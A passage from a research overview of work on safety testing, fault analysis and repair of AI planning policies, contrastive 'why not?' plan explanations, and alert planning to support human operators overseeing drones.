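The methods described so far assume that each action has one known result. In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) extended testing to safety when start states and action outcomes are uncertain. They call a state safe if some policy starting there can avoid every unsafe state, whatever the outcomes of its actions. A safe state is a fault if the tested policy could reach an unsafe state from it.

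They also added *fault analysis*, which looks for the decision that made failure possible. This is an action that the policy takes in a safe state and that may lead to a state from which no policy can guarantee safety. (The paper reserves the word "fault" for these decisions.)

For example, a truck might drive along a line that ends at position 10. At each step it can keep its speed or change it by one unit, and it then moves by its new speed. At position 7 and speed 3, it can still stop at position 10 by braking to 2, then 1, then 0. If the policy keeps the speed at 3, the truck reaches position 10 too fast to stop and leaves the line at the next step, even if it brakes. The faulty decision was at position 7, one step before the accident.

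The procedure has three steps:

1. A fuzzer looks for a run that ends in an unsafe state, choosing the random outcomes that bring the system closest to danger.
2. A search checks whether the states along this run were safe.
3. Working backwards through the run, the program identifies the decisions that led from a safe state to an unsafe one.

The experiments covered 13 types of task, including stacking blocks (Blocksworld), driving a truck on icy roads and balancing a pole. For each task, the team chose the best-performing network that was still unsafe and ran each version of the fuzzer 1,000 times. The fuzzer found many more unsafe runs when it chose dangerous outcomes than when it chose outcomes at random, although no version found any in Blocksworld. The choice made no difference on the deterministic control tasks, because each action there has only one possible outcome.

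TarjanSafe, the best search method overall, tries alternative actions until it finds a goal or a cycle that the system can follow forever without danger. It decided most states in a fraction of a second. It found at least one faulty decision in 86% of the unsafe runs, and nearly always exactly one. Some failures in the other 14% may also have been avoidable, because the search can run out of time or memory.

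The team expected that searching for safe policies that differ from the tested one only once or twice per run would be easier. Finding one would be useful to engineers because it would show that changing a single decision is enough. But these searches were no faster at confirming faults, and they missed many of them. A safe cycle often repeats the changed decision, which uses up the one or two differences allowed.

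TarjanSafe can take exponential time, though it rarely did on these tasks. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) constructs a task with 2*d* + 2 states in which the algorithm has to follow 2^*d* paths. With *d* = 30, it has to follow over a billion paths through 62 states. The paper's alternative, iPI, starts from an initial policy and changes it only where it finds a problem. Its running time grows at most polynomially with the number of states and actions. It was about as fast as TarjanSafe on the earlier tasks and far faster on one based on the game Flappy Bird.

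The 2025 safety paper acknowledges TUPLES and the research training group on neuroexplicit models, as well as a Flemish programme, but not TRR 248. It therefore counts as related research, although it builds directly on the centre's 2022 method.

### Using the results to improve policies

Faults found by testing can serve as starting points for further training. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2023), by Timo P. Gros, Hoffmann and others, used deep statistical model checking to choose start states for safer training. In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (2025), Eniser, Lin and colleagues used test results to choose them. They tested the policy 50 times during training and began some of the later training runs from the faults they had found. Their oracle compares total rewards over a limited number of random runs, so its verdicts are less certain than those described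 above.

They compared policies with similar rewards on six games and driving simulations, training five times with each method. The new method clearly reduced the number of faults in Lunar Lander and Highway, slightly reduced it in two others, and gave mixed results in the last two. Policies with high rewards became somewhat rarer overall. TRR 248 and the German research ministry's MAC-MERLin project funded this work.

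Tests can also help developers choose among the many versions of a policy that training produces. In *On Picking Good Policies* (2025), Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues scored each version by the validation tasks it solved, the test states it solved and the faults found in it. On Miconic, a lift-scheduling benchmark, the chosen policies solved all 70 final tasks, compared with an average of 48.8 under the original ASNets rule. Much of this gain came from using validation tasks, since policies chosen only by the number of these they solved completed 66 final tasks. But the full score also reduced the share of confirmed faults from 66.7% to 47.5%. On Spanner, another benchmark, policies chosen by validation tasks alone solved 81.8 of 84 final tasks, compared with 73.0 for those chosen by the full score. Using the scores to guide training helped mainly when training was short. TUPLES and TRR 248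 funded the study.

The largest measured gains came from repairing policies directly. *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* (Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, 2025) does this for ensembles of decision trees instead of neural networks. Each tree assigns a state to one leaf, which holds a score for every action, and the policy takes the possible action with the highest total score. To repair a faulty decision, the program changes the scores in the relevant leaves as little as possible so that another action has the highest total. It then retests the policy, and once it finds no more faulty decisions, it runs a verifier. The table shows four of the tasks.

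| Task | Unsafe start states, before and after | Runs that reach the goal, before and after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga (Airbus logistics), 4 jigs | 100% → 0% | 85.0% → 100% | verified safe |
| Truck on a long one-way line | 100% → 1.2% | 0% → 98.8% | safer, no proof |
| Follow Car | 22.4% → 0% | 77.6% → 100% | safer, no proof |
| Truck on a short icy line | 100% → 100% | 88.2% → 90.9% | no safe policy exists |

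The verifier proved the repaired policy safe in six tasks. The repairs also helped in states that the program had not specifically corrected. In the Beluga task, blocking only the individual faulty decisions left 79.1% of the start states unsafe. The exception to the good results was Blocksworld, where one policy's success rate fell from 91.8% to 37.3% because the repairs made it loop. The research training group and Flemish funders paid for this study, so it is not one of the centre's results either.

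All these improvements take place before a policy goes into service. C6 also aims to safeguard policies at run time, but it is unclear whether the project has published any results on this. Jain and colleagues mention shielding, which blocks dangerous actions while a system runs, only as future work. The programme that Vinzent (2026) posted for the group's seminar on trusted planning covers verification, testing and repair, but not run-time safeguards.

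## Explaining plans and informing the human overseer

Hoffmann and his colleagues have developed ways to answer "why not?" questions about plans, interactive visualizations of what a policy does, and alerts that take account of what the operator already knows. These are for people such as someone who wonders why a plan leaves out a delivery, or an operator who has seconds to notice a failing drone. Proofs and tests, which help engineers decide whether to rely on a policy, are less useful to them.

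### Answering "why not?"

Researchers call the answer to a "why not?" question a *contrastive explanation*, because it compares what a plan does with what the user expected. Earlier systems produced one alternative plan that did what the user had asked about, then showed how it differed from the original. But some of those differences may be unrelated to the question. In *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, Eifler, Cashmore, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) proposed reporting what all such alternatives have in common.

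Suppose the budget is 10 and the goals A, B and C cost 4, 5 and 3. Any two fit within the budget, but all three cost 12. If the plan achieves A and B and the user asks "why not C?", the answer is "achieving C would mean giving up A or B".

The method works with plan properties, features that a plan either has or lacks. One property *entails* another if every possible plan with the first also has the second. Here, every plan within the budget that achieves C must miss A or B:

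C ⇒ ¬(A ∧ B).

Such a statement holds exactly when no plan can achieve all the goals on both sides. The program can therefore derive every answer from the *minimal conflicts*, which the paper calls minimal unsolvable goal subsets. No plan achieves all the goals in such a set, but dropping any one goal makes the rest achievable together. With a budget of 10, the only minimal conflict is {A, B, C}. With a budget of 7, a plan can still achieve both A and C, but no plan can combine B with either of them, so the minimal conflicts are {A, B} and {B, C}. A user who has a plan for A and C and asks for B then learns that achieving B means giving up both A and C.

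The conflicts also show which goals a user could give up. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), which presents a framework for explaining plans through a language model, pairs the conflicts with *minimal correction sets*. Each is a set of goals whose removal makes the remaining goals achievable, while removing only part of the set would not. Each set contains at least one goal from every conflict. With a budget of 7, the user can drop either B alone or both A and C.

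A plan property can also describe how the plan reaches its goals, such as using the same truck for two packages. *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020) added properties about the order of events, such as delivering one package before another. The program turns each property into an extra goal, so the same analysis covers all of them. In one example, the result is that if the blue truck visits the café, either package 3 stays undelivered or packages 2 and 3 travel in different trucks.

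### Finding the conflicts

In the example with A, B and C, adding the costs is enough to reveal the conflict. In most planning tasks, a planner has to test the combinations, because two deliveries may share a trip and their combined cost is then not the sum of their separate costs.

One method begins with all the goals and removes them one at a time until a plan exists. With a budget of 10, it finds no plan for {A, B, C}, then finds one for each of the three pairs and stops. Another begins with no goals and adds them, which works better if only a few goals can be achieved together. In the worst case, the number of planner calls grows exponentially with the number of goals, and 15 goals have 32,768 combinations. Answering a single question takes less work, because the program can make the requested goals mandatory and search only for what they rule out.

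The second 2020 paper introduced two faster algorithms that avoid starting a new search for every combination of goals. One computes a compact representation of all states the system can reach within the budget, then checks each combination against it. The other searches the states once, records the largest combinations it reaches, and abandons any state that cannot lead to a new combination. On 1,600 tasks whose budget equalled the cost of the best known plan, the first algorithm found all conflicts in 1,533, compared with 901 for the best earlier method.

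These explanations are true to the planner's model, since they hold for every plan the model allows. But if the model omits a shortcut, a conflict may not exist in reality. In the centre's terms, the set of conflicts is the explication and the sentence shown to the user is the explanation. It shows which goals conflict but not why, and it concerns plans, not the choices of a neural policy.

### Testing the answers with users

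*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) presents a web tool built around this method. The user selects the properties that a plan must have, receives a plan, asks about missing properties and then changes the selection. Six planning researchers from Hoffmann's group tried the tool, but only three of them could ask questions. Those three each reached 9 of 14 points, in an average of 6.3 rounds. Of the other three, one gave up after five rounds, and two used all ten rounds and averaged 8.5 points. The groups were too small to support a conclusion.

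The main study, *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, followed two years later. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022) recruited 100 lay people online for each of three tasks. In Transport, participants planned package deliveries with limited fuel; in Parent's Afternoon, they fitted family errands around opening times; and in Rovers, they planned data collection on Mars. Only half the participants could ask questions. Each property was worth a fixed number of points, and a high total earned a bonus of up to £2.50 on top of the basic £5. The planner did not use the points, so participants had to find good combinations of properties themselves.

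| Task | Plan properties | Minimal conflicts | Advantage for people who could ask questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 15 | 37 | significant from 15 minutes onwards |
| Parent's Afternoon | 13 | 25 | significant throughout |
| Rovers | 14 | 102 | not significant |

The group with explanations had the higher average score throughout all three tasks, but in Rovers the other group had almost caught up after 30 minutes. The gap in Rovers was wider among people who had used the tool before, though still not significant. On average, participants rated the explanations 6 out of 7 for helpfulness.

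The team excluded people who could ask questions but never did, which probably favoured the explanations, and reported a dropout rate of 25% among first-time users. It could not apply the same filter to the group that was unable to ask questions. If people who ask nothing also tend to make less effort, removing them raised the explanation group's average. The study is therefore better evidence about people who use the explanations than about everyone who is offered them.

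The participants were also not the intended users, who would be experts with their own preferences. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2021) reported an earlier version of the study, with 40 people per task, in *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*. They called NASA employees the perfect test group for Rovers but said administrative reasons ruled them out.

The 2022 study also asked participants who received no explanations what they would have liked to know. Of their answers, 16% described dependencies between properties, which the method provides. Another 14% concerned the model itself, such as whether one truck could pick up a package that another had left behind, and the tool does not answer such questions.

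XPP and the centre both contributed to the tool and the 2022 study. The tool's acknowledgements list an award from the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, XPP's funder, and add that the centre also supported Rebecca Eifler. The 2022 study acknowledges both grants. Daniele Magazzeni, Hoffmann's partner in XPP, co-wrote the founding paper, which suggests that the idea originated in XPP.

### Visualising what a policy does

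Hoffmann has worked with Stefan Gumhold's group in Dresden on interactive tools that let analysts explore simulated runs of learned policies. The FAI Group presents this work as a way to find out what a policy has learned and whether its strategy is sensible, neither of which can be determined from an estimated failure probability. According to Hoffmann, the work received a best paper award at the 2022 International Conference on Information Visualisation (IV'22).

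A visualization of simulated runs can represent the system faithfully because it directly shows what the policy did in the simulation. Like deep statistical model checking, it misses any failure that occurs in none of the runs. It also doesn't show why the network chose an action, so the analyst has to infer the reason and may get it wrong.

The FAI Group's description gives no figures on how much the tools improve an analyst's judgement. E4's plan to retrain policies after visual inspection would let engineers test this in practice by comparing the number of faults before and after retraining.

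### How a speaker chooses a message

An operator who oversees several drones may have no time to explore a picture or ask questions. Project E6 therefore studies what an interface should tell the operator, and when. It starts from the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which the cognitive scientists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. The model describes how speakers leave out what they expect their listeners to infer.

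Let *p* be the thing the speaker wants to refer to and *u* a possible message. The listener combines the probability that a speaker would choose *u* for *p* with a prior expectation P(*p*):

L(*p* | *u*) ∝ S(*u* | *p*) · P(*p*).

The speaker predicts this interpretation and weighs it against the cost C(*u*) of the message, such as its length:

S(*u* | *p*) ∝ exp(ln L(*p* | *u*) − C(*u*)).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the values still need scaling to add up to 1. To avoid a circular definition, the listener's formula uses a simple speaker who picks at random among all the messages that apply to *p*.

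Suppose drone 3's battery is low, and the interface can announce either "drone 3, battery low", with a penalty of 0.6, or just "battery low", with a penalty of 0.4. The short message could also refer to drone 2. An operator who has heard that drone 3 may have trouble assigns a 90% probability to the message being about drone 3. For this operator, the short message scores ln 0.9 − 0.4 ≈ −0.51 and the full one ln 1 − 0.6 = −0.6, so the interface favors the short one. An operator who considers both drones equally likely would often misunderstand the short message. Its score drops to ln 0.5 − 0.4 ≈ −1.09, so the interface favors the full one.

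### Planning a sequence of alerts

The standard RSA model chooses one message about a given subject in a world that does not change. But a drone operator may face several problems within seconds, and each alert delays the next. *Planning Ahead with RSA* (Das, Duff and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to choose a sequence of alerts. Hoffmann and Demberg were co-authors. The paper won the best student paper award at AAMAS 2026, a conference on autonomous agents, and its acknowledgements mention only TRR 248.

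The extended model predicts how each alert will change what the operator believes. Let *b* be the probability that the operator assigns to the true current value of, say, a battery level, and let *a* be the attention that an alert draws to it. After the alert, that probability becomes

*b*′ = *a* + (1 − *a*)·*b*.

If *b* is 0.2, an alert with *a* = 0.9 raises it to 0.92, while one with *a* = 0.1 raises it only to 0.28. The result also affects how the operator will interpret the next alert. At every time step, the program adds up these probabilities for all values critical at that step. It then compares the possible sequences over seven time steps and chooses the one with the highest total.

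A full alert such as "drone 4, battery low" takes three steps, naming only the battery takes two, and a beep takes one. No other alert can begin in the meantime, so a longer message leaves less time for other problems. The program can also stay silent, or warn about a value shortly before it becomes critical.

The team compared four versions in 800 simulated trials, each with four drones and 24 values, of which two to four became critical. The baseline tracked beliefs but chose one alert at a time and assumed the same expectations for every user. One version added planning ahead, another added a model of the particular user, and the full version had both. Each addition raised the score, and the full version did best, especially when many problems occurred in quick succession. In one trial with four problems, the baseline gave two full alerts and scored 9.65, while the full version fitted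 in a beep, a short alert and a full alert and scored 12.29.

The users were simulated, and the planner knew their initial beliefs and everything that would happen to the drones. The full version searched for the highest score under these assumptions, so the setup largely guaranteed that it would score best. The experiment shows when such planning could matter, but it did not test whether people would understand the shortened alerts.

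### The planner with real listeners

In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested the same planner with 114 people. Hoffmann was not an author of this study. Participants watched 24 changing numbers for four drones and had to click each value that became critical. Before each of 20 scenes, a briefing told them about either 75% or 30% of the coming problems. The planner chose the spoken alerts for half the participants. The others heard full alerts in the order the problems arose, until the speaking time ran out.

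People with the planner caught 85.8% of the problems, compared with 78.5% for the others. Almost all of the benefit came in scenes with little briefing, where the rates were 86.0% and 74.5%. After a fuller briefing, the rates were 85.7% and 82.4%, and the difference was not significant. In the simulations, by contrast, modelling the user's beliefs had helped most when users already knew a lot. The two experiments used different baselines, and well-briefed people may have needed less help.

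People usually understood the incomplete alerts. Their first click was correct after 92.7% of them, although they would have chosen correctly only 29% of the time from the words alone. By the end of the scene, they had found a correct value after 95.3% of the incomplete alerts and 97.9% of the full ones. They responded about half a second sooner to the incomplete alerts, measured from the start of the message.

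These results do not show that shorter wording caused the improvement, because the planner also differed in which problems it mentioned and when. The planner mentioned 94.1% of the problems that the briefing had left out, while the simple system mentioned 38.3%. For problems that arose late in a scene, the figures were 83.2% and zero. The team used the planner unchanged, so part of this advantage may come from information about what would happen next, which a real control centre would not have.

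The planner also had the contents of each briefing. If a real interface overestimates what an operator knows, a true but incomplete alert could direct attention to the wrong drone. One participant objected that the system should name the drone with the problem if it can identify it. People's beliefs after each scene were about equally accurate in both groups, so the planner did not give them a more accurate overall picture. It helped them act in time, but a person who has to hand over control or investigate an incident also needs to remember what happened.

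### Learning when to highlight

Another E6 study, *Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (Klößner, Belo and colleagues, 2026), used visual highlights instead of speech. Hoffmann and Feit co-authored it, and TRR 248 funded it. A reinforcement learning program learned which of 32 dashboard values to highlight. It trained with a model of human gaze that predicts where an operator will look next. When the simulated operator looks at a value, the program updates the operator's belief about it, while beliefs about the other values gradually go out of date.

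The program loses points for each gap between belief and reality, weighted by importance, and for each highlight. It loses 100 points for each time step that a rotor failure goes unnoticed and 500 for a highlight, so a one-step highlight is worthwhile only if it prevents more than about five steps of ignorance of the failure. The penalty discourages highlighting everything.

In one example, drone 3 encountered dangerous wind just as its broken rotor started working again. The program highlighted only the rotor and removed the highlight once the simulated operator had looked at both values. In other cases it failed to highlight a value when doing so would probably have helped. The team reported only qualitative observations and had not yet tested the method with real users. The highlighting program is itself a learned action policy, so engineers would have to check it for faults as well.
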